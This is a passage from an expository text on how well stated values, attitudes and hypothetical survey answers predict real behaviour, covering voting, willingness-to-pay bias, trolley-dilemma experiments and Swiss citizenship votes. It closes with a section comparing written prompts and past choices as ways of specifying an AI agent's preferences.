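Universalism had the strongest link to voting, and people who valued it more tended to vote for culturally liberal and economically left-wing parties. Values accounted for more of the vote among people with a university degree (13% for cultural issues and 10% for economic ones) than among everyone else (5% and 3%). Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that graduates can better match their votes to their values because they know more about what parties stand for. They call this explanation tentative, since family background and class may also have less influence on how graduates vote.

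This study wasn't prospective either, because the election came before the questionnaire. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen give an example of how a vote might change a value. A person who votes for a party because its leader has a nice voice may hear the party talk about the environment and come to care about nature.

Attitudes to the candidates themselves predict votes far better. In the 1984 survey, Kaiser and Wilson used 44 answers about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, collected before the election. These answers correctly identified people's self-reported votes about 88% of the time, compared with 58% for guessing Reagan every time. The two studies use different measures of accuracy, so we can't subtract one result from the other, but the matching principle would lead us to expect this difference.

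### Why values predict less than intentions

A value is several steps removed from behaviour, and its correlation with each successive step is weaker. Suppose valuing nature correlates 0.40 with a favourable attitude to saving energy. The energy-saving meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.565 between attitudes and intentions, and Sheeran's average for intentions and behaviour was 0.53. If values are linked to behaviour only through attitudes and then intentions, the value will correlate with the behaviour at 0.40 × 0.565 × 0.53, or about 0.12. Asking about the intention directly skips the first two steps, leaving a correlation of 0.53.

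Most acts also serve some values at the expense of others. The European Social Survey gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity and security but conflict with hedonism and stimulation. The Polish data fit this: church attendance correlates at 0.33 with tradition, 0.15 with the security of society and −0.20 with hedonism. By the time Anna forms an intention, she has already weighed nature against her savings and free time, and her rating for nature alone doesn't reflect the result of that weighing.

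The same value can also lead to different behaviour in different places. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen found that people who valued tradition tended to vote for economically right-wing parties in Western Europe but for left-wing ones in post-communist countries, where the past that traditional voters might want to preserve included more redistribution. How well a value predicts voting can also depend on which issues a party emphasises. Valuing security went with voting for a culturally traditional party when cultural issues were prominent in the party's programme, but there was almost no link when they weren't.

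Short questionnaires weaken the correlations further. If a perfectly measured value correlated 0.30 with a behaviour, a score from the 21-portrait version, whose alpha averages 0.57, would correlate at about 0.30 × √0.57, or 0.23.

### Adding up many acts

A researcher who wants to know whether Anna's concern for nature affects her life should look at more than one trip. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries* (2022) explains that protecting the environment takes many different acts, such as cycling, recycling and avoiding meat, so researchers need to observe a range of them to judge someone's commitment.

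In 1976, Russell Weigel and Lee Newman tested whether environmental attitudes predicted recorded behaviour. They measured the attitudes of 44 residents of an American town, then gave them opportunities over several months to sign and circulate petitions, pick up litter and put out material for recycling. Attitudes correlated 0.29 on average with a single act, but 0.62 with an index combining all the acts. The sample was small, so the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.77, but the study meets most of the conditions for a fair test.

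The increase follows from simple arithmetic. If *k* acts each have an average correlation of r̄ with a value and an average correlation of ρ (rho) with one another, and all vary equally, their total correlates with the value at

r = k r̄ / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

In the Polish study, the ten acts most closely related to concern for nature had an average correlation of 0.17 with that value, and their total had a correlation of 0.34 with it. These figures fit the formula if the acts correlated with one another at about 0.16. Adding more acts of the same kind would then give the following results.

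| Acts added up | Correlation with the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| Any larger number | At most 0.42 |

Stated values predict a total of several acts better than a single act because chance events that affect single acts, such as a strike or a sold-out train, tend to cancel out. This improvement has a limit because the acts also share causes other than the value. For example, having a garden makes both composting and planting easier.

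For each of the 19 values, the total of ten acts correlated with the value at between 0.25 and 0.45, with an average of 0.32. These figures are probably too high, because Skimina and colleagues picked the ten acts with the strongest correlations out of 209 and then tested their total on the same people. If none of the acts were related to a value, the ten largest correlations would still average about 0.09 by chance in a sample of this size. If the acts were also unrelated to one another, their total would correlate with the value at about 0.28. The correlations of 0.45 for tradition and for self-direction in thought are well above that, but the lowest correlations may be mostly due to chance. A fairer method would be to choose the acts using half the participants and test how well their total correlates with the value in the other half.

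### The cost of acting on an attitude

In 1963, the psychologist Donald Campbell offered a different explanation for results like LaPiere's. Writing "no" in a letter is easy, while turning away two polite guests at the desk is awkward and may cause a scene. A hotel manager with a moderate prejudice might therefore refuse Chinese guests by letter but accept them in person. Campbell argued that this is no more inconsistent than clearing a low fence and failing to clear a high one. A manager who turned the couple away in person but accepted Chinese guests by letter would have been inconsistent.

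Kaiser and Wilson call the modern version of this idea the *Campbell paradigm*. It uses the Rasch model, which has the same form as the logit formula from choice models:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = attitude − cost

P is the probability that a person performs the act. The cost includes effort, time, money and social disapproval, and the model assumes it is about the same for everyone in a given society. Suppose Anna's attitude to protecting the environment is 1 and her colleague Jonas's is −1. The costs below are invented.

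| Act | Cost | Anna | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that nature is important | −3 | 98% | 88% |
| Paying €30 extra for the train | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| Giving up flying | 4 | 5% | 1% |

Anna and Jonas will probably both say that nature is important, and probably neither will give up flying. Anna is still more likely than Jonas to act, however demanding the action is, even though an observer might call them both hypocrites.

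Differences in difficulty also limit how high a correlation can be. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say that nature is important, and 10 of those 80 take the train but none of the other 20 do. The correlation is only 0.17, the highest these totals allow. With LaPiere's figures, where 92% refused by letter and one place in 251 refused in person, the highest possible correlation is about 0.02. A low correlation between an easy statement and a difficult act is therefore poor evidence that the statement was insincere.

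*Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (2014) describes a test by Kaiser and Schultz in which the environmental attitudes of 3,338 people correlated 0.54 with their behaviour. The strength of the link did not depend on how difficult an act was, as long as between 5% and 95% of people performed it. Some researchers had expected attitudes to matter more for difficult acts, or mainly for acts of medium difficulty.

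Critics, who at first included Campbell himself, objected that the argument is circular. If a researcher infers from Anna's train trips that she cares about the environment, that attitude can't explain the trips. Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of acts or statements and use it to explain others, as they did with opinions of the candidates and later votes. This answers the logical objection. But researchers in this tradition usually measure environmental attitudes by asking about past behaviour, so a high correlation may mainly show that people who do some green things also do others.

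Researchers could also label whatever stopped someone from acting a "cost" after the fact. To prevent this, Kaiser and Wilson require researchers to predict which acts should be harder and then check that fewer people do them. Kaiser and Wilson made no such prediction for the 1984 election data, so those results support the claim that well-matched attitudes predict behaviour more than they support the argument about cost.

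The difficulty of acting also can't explain everyone who acts against their own statement. Saying that you will vote is easier than voting, yet most of the people in Rogers and Aida's 2008 data who said they would not vote did vote. Campbell would count these cases as real inconsistencies, unless people had changed their minds or never meant their answer as a prediction.

### Whether values cause behaviour or summarise it

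Anna may take trains because she values nature, or she may have concluded that she values nature after noticing that she takes trains and recycles. In the second case, her statement that she values nature summarises her habits, and it could still predict her next trip.

Past behaviour is a strong predictor of later behaviour. *Laying the Foundation for Pregnancy Physical Activity Profiling* cites a meta-analysis in which adding past behaviour to the theory of planned behaviour explained a further 10.9% of the variance in health behaviour. In another meta-analysis, past behaviour weakened the link between intentions and later behaviour but did not remove it, so intentions still help predict behaviour once past behaviour is taken into account. A value held earlier may also have produced the habit, so past behaviour can't simply be treated as a rival cause.

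Measuring the same people repeatedly can help show which comes first. Hagger and Hamilton pooled 87 longitudinal tests of the theory of planned behaviour and found that attitudes and intentions predicted later changes in line with the theory, with little sign of influence in the other direction. They acknowledge that these data are still correlational. The tests also concerned attitudes and intentions about particular acts, so they don't show whether broad values work the same way.

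Experiments on values themselves are rarer. Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland reported in 2002 that reminding people of environmental values led them to make greener choices only if those values were already central to how they saw themselves. If values only summarised past behaviour, the reminder should have made no difference, so the result suggests that a value can influence a choice when something brings it to mind.

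The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that Milton Rokeach ran with American students in the late 1960s. He showed some of them that students tended to rank freedom first among 18 values and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Months later, those he had shown this ranked equality higher than a comparison group did, and were more likely to respond when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, invited them by letter to join. These responses left a record and took place outside the experiment. However, Rokeach had also shown the students how rankings of equality related to support for civil rights, so he may have changed their attitudes to civil rights directly.

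There is therefore good evidence that intentions cause behaviour, but only thin, suggestive evidence that broad values do. Anna's answers can help forecast her next visit to her sister whether or not her values cause her behaviour. Whether they do matters more if she moves to a country where she has no travel habits. A value that guides her choices would still influence how she gets around there, but answers that only summarise her old habits might not apply.

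## Testing hypothetical answers against choices with real stakes

Anna can tell a researcher that she would pay €30 extra for the train without having to pay it. To find out how much this matters, researchers ask people a hypothetical question and then give them, or similar people, the same choice for real.

### Errors in level and errors in ranking

Suppose Ida, Karim and Lena each say how much they would give to a nature reserve, and a month later a collector comes to the door. The table shows two ways this could turn out.

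| | Said | Gave, outcome A | Gave, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | €20 | €10 | €60 |
| Karim | €40 | €20 | €20 |
| Lena | €60 | €30 | €40 |
| Average | €40 | €20 | €40 |
| Correlation with what they said | | 1 | −0.5 |

In outcome A, the answers have an *error in level*. Each is twice the gift, but the answers put the three people in the right order, so the reserve could predict every gift exactly by halving them. In outcome B, the average is right but the answers have an *error in ranking*, because Ida promised the least and gave the most. Multiplying all the answers by the same number would not correct this, since their order would stay the same.

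*Hypothetical bias* is the average difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Economists often report it as a ratio, which is 2 in outcome A and 1 in outcome B. The ratio measures only the error in level, so someone who looked only at the ratio would trust the answers in outcome B. Those answers would serve a reserve that needs the right total to plan its budget, but a researcher who wants to know whether Ida cares more about nature than Karim does needs the right ranking.

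Many studies ask one group of people a hypothetical question and offer a different group the same choice with real stakes. The difference between the two groups' averages shows how far hypothetical answers are too high or too low overall. To measure how accurately those answers rank people, researchers need both the hypothetical answer and the real choice from each person.

### Getting people to reveal what they would pay

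A purchase doesn't show the most that someone would have paid. Karim may buy a backpack for €25 when he would have paid up to €30. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that reveals this maximum. Karim states the highest price he would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than his, he has to buy the backpack at the drawn price. Otherwise he can't buy it.

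Suppose the backpack is worth €30 to Karim. If he states €40 and the researcher draws €35, he has to pay €5 more than it is worth to him. If he states €20 and the researcher draws €25, he misses a purchase that would have left him €5 better off. Stating a lower price can't make the backpack cheaper, so he does best to state €30. In the hypothetical version, the researcher asks the most he would pay but sells him nothing.

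### How large the bias is

Four meta-analyses reach very different conclusions about how closely hypothetical answers match choices with real stakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies of many kinds of goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt limited theirs to consumer goods and services. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence again, and a later update covered 462 observations.

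| Meta-analysis | Stated amount divided by amount paid |
|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 83 observations | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, 115 observations | Average 1.21 |
| Kanya and colleagues | Average 3.2 |
| Update, 462 observations | About 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers average the ratios. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ratios run from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very high ones pull up the mean. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 8.0. The median is 1.4 and the mean is 2.6, although no study found a ratio near 2.6. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back, another common method, gives 1.8. The fair comparison for Kanya and colleagues' 3.2 is Murphy and colleagues' mean of 2.60, not their median of 1.35, so the two results are much closer than they look.

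The goods also differ. People have often bought things like a backpack before and know roughly what they cost, but few have paid to protect a wetland. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay. Some of that difference may arise because people pay less than a public good is worth to them. Karim may value the reserve at €40 but give €20 because he expects others to pay for it. Murphy and colleagues treat real payments as the true value, so they would count his accurate €40 answer as an overstatement.

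The rules for including studies matter too. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies with both hypothetical and real values but used only 28. Among other things, they required each study to have used the same method for both, since an open question and an auction can produce different answers even when both are hypothetical. They point to one earlier study that used different methods and asked people how much they would accept to give something up. Its ratios of hypothetical to real values were at least 17 times the average for other studies that asked this kind of question.

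Finally, the bias seems to grow with the amount. Murphy and colleagues fitted this equation to their data:

ln(paid) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × ln(stated)²

For a stated amount of $7.18, the equation predicts a payment of $3.89, a ratio of 1.84. For $26.55, it predicts $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. (Murphy and colleagues also write that the predicted ratio for $10 is about 1, but this equation gives about 2.) Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for expensive products, which they had expected because people can name a price they couldn't afford. But part of the pattern in Murphy and colleagues' data is automatic, because exaggerating a lot raises both a group's stated amount and its ratio.

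The equation accounts for 83% of the variance in the logarithm of the amounts paid, so hypothetical answers ranked the observations well by how much people paid. This is fairly easy when the stated averages range from 8 cents to $301. The result doesn't show that the answers predict which of two people would pay more for the same backpack.

The direction of the bias is much less in doubt. In an earlier review that Murphy and colleagues cite, stated amounts were too high in 34 of 39 comparisons. But no single correction suits every study. Halving stated amounts, a correction associated with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, would turn Schmidt and Bijmolt's average overstatement of 21% into an understatement of about 40%. Where stated amounts are 3.2 times the real ones, halving them would still leave them 60% too high. Researchers should take the correction from studies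 of similar goods that used a similar question, or offer some participants the real choice.

### What reduces the bias

Some researchers try to prevent exaggeration by reminding people of their budget before they answer. Another method is a "cheap talk" script, which explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the money were real. John List tested such a script in 2001 at a sports card market. It worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers.

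Other researchers correct the answers afterwards by asking people how certain they are. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay €20, but only 30 actually pay.

| Answer | People | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and certain | 32 | 26 |
| Yes, but not certain | 28 | 4 |
| No | 40 | 0 |

If the researcher counts only the people who were certain, the forecast falls from 60 to 32, close to the true figure of 30. The certainty question also shows who was likely to pay, since 81% of the certain people paid and only 14% of the uncertain ones did. Halving the number of yes answers would give the right total too, but it wouldn't show which people were likely to pay.

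In 1997, Patricia Champ and colleagues used this method with donations for removing roads near the Grand Canyon. When they counted only people who were completely certain, the hypothetical donations came close to the real ones. The method's weakness is that researchers often choose the cut-off for "certain" that best matches the real payments. They should then test it on people whose payments they didn't use to choose it.

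Murphy and colleagues tested all such techniques together. In one version of their analysis, real payments were about 34% higher for the same stated amount in studies that used one of the techniques, which means less bias. When they replaced a variable for student participants with one for group settings, the figure fell to 13% and could easily have been due to chance. So these techniques probably help, but this analysis doesn't show by how much.

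The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about which question format produces less bias, but they group the formats differently. Murphy and colleagues counted a simple yes or no to a price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, with real payments about 66% higher for the same stated amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that "indirect" methods, mainly conjoint surveys, increased the bias by 10 percentage points.

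Conjoint surveys could produce more bias than direct questions about what people would pay, if people give price too little weight when they aren't spending money. A direct question draws attention to the price, which may keep answers lower. Suppose a lighter frame adds 2 points to a backpack's score and each extra euro takes off 0.10 points, which makes the frame worth 2 / 0.10, or €20. If people mind each euro only half as much in a hypothetical survey, the same calculation gives €40. The estimated value of every other feature would double too, so the features would still be ranked correctly.

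### One mouse or five

The Moral Machine's dilemmas were also hypothetical, and psychologists have long asked whether answers to such dilemmas show what people would do. Most use versions of the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it is the *utilitarian* choice because it does the least total harm.

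*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether students at Ghent University would act as their hypothetical answers suggested. The students rated the utilitarian option in ten hypothetical dilemmas on a scale from 1 ("absolutely inappropriate") to 5 ("absolutely appropriate"). One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, as the students learned afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

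In the laboratory, 84% of participants pressed the button, but only 66% of those who read about it said they would, so the hypothetical answers underestimated how many people would press. Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether hypothetical answers predicted who would press, by checking whether students who had rated the utilitarian options as more appropriate were more likely to do so. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of pressing are the chance of pressing divided by the chance of not pressing, and the odds ratio is the number that multiplies those odds for each extra point in the ratings. An odds ratio of 1 means no relation.

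| Mouse dilemma | Odds ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.35 | 0.66 to 2.74 |
| Hypothetical | 2.14 | 1.08 to 4.25 |

The ranges are calculated from the published test statistics. With an odds ratio of 1.35, one extra point would raise the probability of pressing from 84% to about 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". The ratings did predict how students felt about the real decision. Those who favoured utilitarian options had fewer doubts and were less uncomfortable. Among students who pressed the button, those who favoured utilitarian options also pressed it sooner.

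### Objections to the mouse experiment

The conclusion drew four published commentaries. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding a significant relation in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the relations differ. The ranges in the table overlap widely, and the difference wasn't significant when Evans and Brandt tested it directly. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this point. They add that the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, so the test can't show that the relations are equal.

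Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the researchers had used the ratings, because students had also rated how appropriate it was not to act, and the real decision was a choice between the two options. Plunkett and Greene therefore subtracted one rating from the other, which raised the odds ratio to 1.56. If there were no relation, an odds ratio at least that far from 1 would arise about 8% of the time. Bostyn and Roets reply that subtracting the ratings assumes both matter equally and discards information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds neither acceptable.

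The experiment can't settle the dispute, because only about 31 of the 192 students refused to press, which leaves little information about what distinguished them from the rest. Bostyn and Roets's method converts the odds ratio of 1.35 to a correlation of about 0.08, with a plausible range from about −0.11 to 0.27. The upper end would be respectable for a psychological measure. The experiment therefore makes a strong relation unlikely but doesn't show that there is none.

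Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, questioned whether the students believed the mice would be shocked. The students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, and Bostyn and colleagues got similar results without the sceptics. Colman and colleagues also noted that in the ten dilemmas the students said what was appropriate, not what they would do. People can think an act is permissible and still not do it.

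They also described an earlier experiment of their own, in which the error in level was in the opposite direction. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal.

| Choice | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Take a meal from one child to save five meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
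| The same, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets suggest that the meals were a different kind of dilemma. The children were thousands of kilometres away, and they gained overall whatever people chose, because the experiment had paid for the meals. These features could explain the difference, but no one has varied them separately. For now, a researcher can't correct answers about moral dilemmas by adding or subtracting a fixed percentage, because even the direction of the error changes.

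In *What we say and what we do*, a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people could keep money by letting someone else receive electric shocks. To make the shocks believable, the researchers introduced participants to the person who would receive them and gave each participant a sample shock. People kept more money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, so they overstated their kindness, much as they overstate what they would give to a good cause.

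### Real shocks to people

The Ghent group later ran a larger test with human beings. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants choose between letting two people receive painful but safe electric shocks and redirecting the electricity to a third person. Participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. To redirect the shock, they had to go over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder.

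In this experiment, hypothetical answers did predict real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions fit the upper part of the range that the mouse experiment had not ruled out, so the two results need not conflict.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that people's first choice did not predict their second. Two-thirds can choose the same way twice even when the two choices are unrelated, if one option is popular. If 79% of people pick that option each time, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33%, will switch.

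The second choice also shows how much a short dilemma can leave out. Some participants thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and others wanted fate to decide. Someone who wants to share out the pain can't show this in a single dilemma, just as someone who wants cars to spare men and women equally often can't show it in a single crash. A person who wants to share out the pain could answer the hypothetical sincerely, and the answer could still poorly predict what they do when the same people face a second shock.

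### Predicting choices four years later

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks in trolley dilemmas with money. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and gave each a $1 bonus. In 15 scenarios, a tram was heading towards other participants' bonuses, with up to five bonuses on each track, and people could do nothing or pull a lever to send it to the side track. Dickinson then carried out the decisions for randomly chosen groups and scenarios, so any choice could cost other participants their bonuses.

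Dickinson classified people by their whole pattern of choices. For example, he counted people as utilitarian if they saved as many bonuses as possible in all 12 scenarios where the tracks held different numbers. The table shows how much more likely people were to fit each pattern if they had fitted the matching one in the hypothetical dilemmas. The figures allow for age, sex and some other differences, and the last column uses the one-sided tests he planned in advance.

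| Pattern | Difference | Result this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always saved the most bonuses | 13 points | 0.3% |
| The same, counting only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks | 7 points | 5.8% |
| At least once did nothing when acting would have saved more | 18 points | 3.5% |
| At least once pulled the lever when this saved nothing or did harm | 13 points | 7.2% |
| At least once pulled the lever when this destroyed more | 5 points | Not significant |

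The first row is the best evidence that hypothetical answers predicted real choices. The 18-point difference looks larger, but a few different decisions could have changed it a great deal, because only about 5% of people (around 14) ever failed to act when acting would have saved more.

The last row is hard to interpret because none of the six earlier dilemmas that Dickinson lists had more people on the side track than on the main one. So the earlier answers couldn't show who would pull the lever when doing so would harm more people.

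Some of the prediction in the other rows may reflect general ability more than moral views. People who scored higher on a test of *cognitive reflection*, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to save the most bonuses and less likely to make harmful choices. Dickinson adjusted for these scores when he calculated the differences, but six questions can't perfectly measure a habit of careful thinking, and someone with that habit will probably read both the hypothetical and the real dilemmas carefully. Personality tests were worse predictors of the real choices. "Dark" traits such as psychopathy had been linked to harmful choices in the hypothetical dilemmas but did not predict more harmful choices over the bonuses.

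### Why the dilemma experiments differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Mice | Shocks to people | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with real choices | 192 | 794 | 301 |
| Harm | Painful shocks, never delivered | Painful shocks, delivered | Losing $1 |
| Time since hypothetical answers | 1–2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4–5 years |
| Real choices per person | 1 | 2 | 15 |
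| Did hypothetical answers predict? | Not detectably | Moderately | For some patterns |

Sample size is probably an important part of the explanation. With 794 people, the typical error in a correlation is about half as large as with 192, so the larger experiment could detect a relation that the smaller one would often miss.

How closely the hypothetical choice matches the real one also matters, as it does for attitudes. Dickinson used trolley dilemmas for both and changed only what was on the tracks. The Ghent students rated dilemmas about killing people, often with their own hands, and then decided whether to redirect a shock between mice. But matching can't be the whole explanation, since the participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* also went from imagined deaths to real shocks. Dickinson's 15 choices should also be more informative than a single button press, because one slip or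 passing mood has less effect on the result.

The long gap makes Dickinson's result more impressive, since people are unlikely to have remembered their old answers and tried to match them. Its main weakness is the stakes, because losing a dollar is unpleasant, but seeing someone in pain may bring out feelings that a person reading about a tram doesn't anticipate. Dickinson calls for tests with different stakes, which a researcher could run by offering bonuses of $1, $20 and $100 to different groups and checking whether the hypothetical answers predict equally well in each.

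### Survey answers and Swiss citizenship votes

Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey answers with real votes on citizenship applications. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received leaflets describing each applicant's characteristics, such as age, education and country of origin, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic had affected the votes.

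*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015) showed Swiss citizens similar descriptions of invented applicants and asked who should get citizenship. Some people read a vignette, a short text about an applicant, while others saw the applicant's features in a table, as in a conjoint survey. Some judged one applicant at a time and others saw two side by side. In one version, people had to choose between the two.

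The survey answers reproduced the effects of the applicants' features well. The closest match came from a conjoint table that showed two applicants side by side and let people accept or reject each one. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. Seeing two applicants together may have made people read the details more carefully. The same format did considerably worse with a sample of students, so accuracy also depends on who is surveyed.

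The comparison tests the effects of applicants' features, not the overall level of support. Suppose voters reject 40% of applicants from one country and 20% from another, while survey respondents reject 30% and 10%. The survey matches the 20-point difference but underestimates the rejection rate for both groups by 10 points. When respondents have to pick one of two applicants, they reject exactly half of them, whatever voters would do.

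Because the ballots were secret, the researchers also couldn't check whether any one person voted the way they had answered. The survey could have matched the votes on average even if many people would have voted differently from their answers.

The Swiss votes were also unusually easy to imitate in a survey. Voters and respondents judged strangers from similar written descriptions, and neither group had to pay anything or watch what happened next. The stakes were high for the applicants but low for each voter, because a single ballot would rarely change the result. A survey is less likely to match behaviour as closely when the person choosing has to give up money or press a button on someone's shoulder.

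## Choosing between written instructions and past choices when specifying an AI's values

The designer of an AI agent that books Anna's travel can ask her for instructions, give the agent her past bookings, or do both. This is *value specification*, which means using rules, examples or feedback to tell an AI system what to aim for and respect. If the agent misjudges Anna, it buys the wrong ticket, whereas a researcher would only make a wrong prediction.

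### The designer's options

| Method | What people supply | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A prompt or a list of rules | The system will apply the words as their writer would |
| Comparisons | Picks between two answers | One score explains the picks and holds for new answers |
| Observed use | Clicks, purchases, time spent | People do more of what they want |
| Mixture | Several of these | The system can tell which to follow in a conflict |

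Written instructions can cover cases that have never come up, but people leave things out of them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but didn't think to rule out.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* uses picks between two answers, like Hugo's. Developers use the logit formula to fit a *reward model*, which gives higher scores to the answers people tend to pick. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

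Most of the picks raters make between answers are stated preferences, because a rater usually doesn't have to rely on the answer they pick. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also calls them stated preferences. They do look like revealed preferences, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of such picks to the economic theory of revealed preference.

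Observed use reveals preferences in the economist's sense, because a user who clicks on a post gets to see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. They also describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms also predict how users would answer survey questions, such as "How interested are you in this post?", and use those predictions to rank posts. Engagement still has the most weight in the rankings, partly because platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks.

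### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent learns more from people's instructions or from their choices. They analysed data from 267 American adults, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for a well-known kind of inconsistency. With their choices still in view, participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences. They also said whether an agent acting for them should get the choices or the prompt. They then chose from 13 new pairs of the same kinds.

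For each participant, the researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the prompt. Each copy then chose between the new lotteries on the participant's behalf. One decision, drawn at random from an agent's choices or the participant's own, determined a bonus, so participants had a reason to write a useful prompt. When they made their own new choices, they didn't know the researchers would use those choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make them match their prompts.

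| Information the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None about the participant | 65% |
| Two of the easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 3-point advantage of choices over prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared in all three kinds of question. It is small, amounting to about 0.4 more correct predictions per 13 questions. But an agent given no information about the participant was already right 65% of the time, so the prompt added 6 points and the choices added 9, which is 50% more. Two hard choices, or two from the pairs that tested for inconsistency, predicted as well as the prompt. A standard economic model fitted to all 13 choices was right 75% of the time, so Claude used the choices about as well as a formula designed for the purpose.

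The prompts Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, so words can convey nearly everything the choices do. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, and people's averaged 239. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" more often, while people used "highest" and "chance" more often. Claude's prompts were summaries of the choices, so these results don't show that people could have written such prompts with more effort.

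The quality of the summary also matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it predicted 71% of choices from prompts it had written, no better than from the prompts people wrote themselves. With Claude's prompts, it reached 74%. A designer who has a model summarise someone's choices should therefore test the summary on held-out choices.

### Differences between people

The choices predicted better for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, while the two tied for 27%. Much of this split could be luck. The two agents disagreed on about 25% of the questions, or roughly three of each person's 13, and one of them was right each time. Since the choices led by 3 points overall, the agent using them must have been the right one on about 14% of all questions, and the agent using the prompt on about 11%. If those odds were the same for every participant, we would expect the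 choices to win for about 47% of people and the prompt for 31%, with ties for 22%, which is close to the actual split.

There is better evidence of a real difference between people whose choices fit standard theory and people whose choices don't. Someone might take €30 for certain over an 80% chance of €40, but prefer a 20% chance of €40 to a 25% chance of €30. Under standard theory, the preference shouldn't change, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Participants could show up to four reversals like this. For each reversal a person showed, the prompt was 4.1 points less accurate, while the choices were only 2.6 points less accurate. The prompt and the choices were about equally accurate for people with no reversals, but the choices were about 7 points more accurate for people with four. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to explain.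 For example, they may dislike risk and also treat small and large chances differently.

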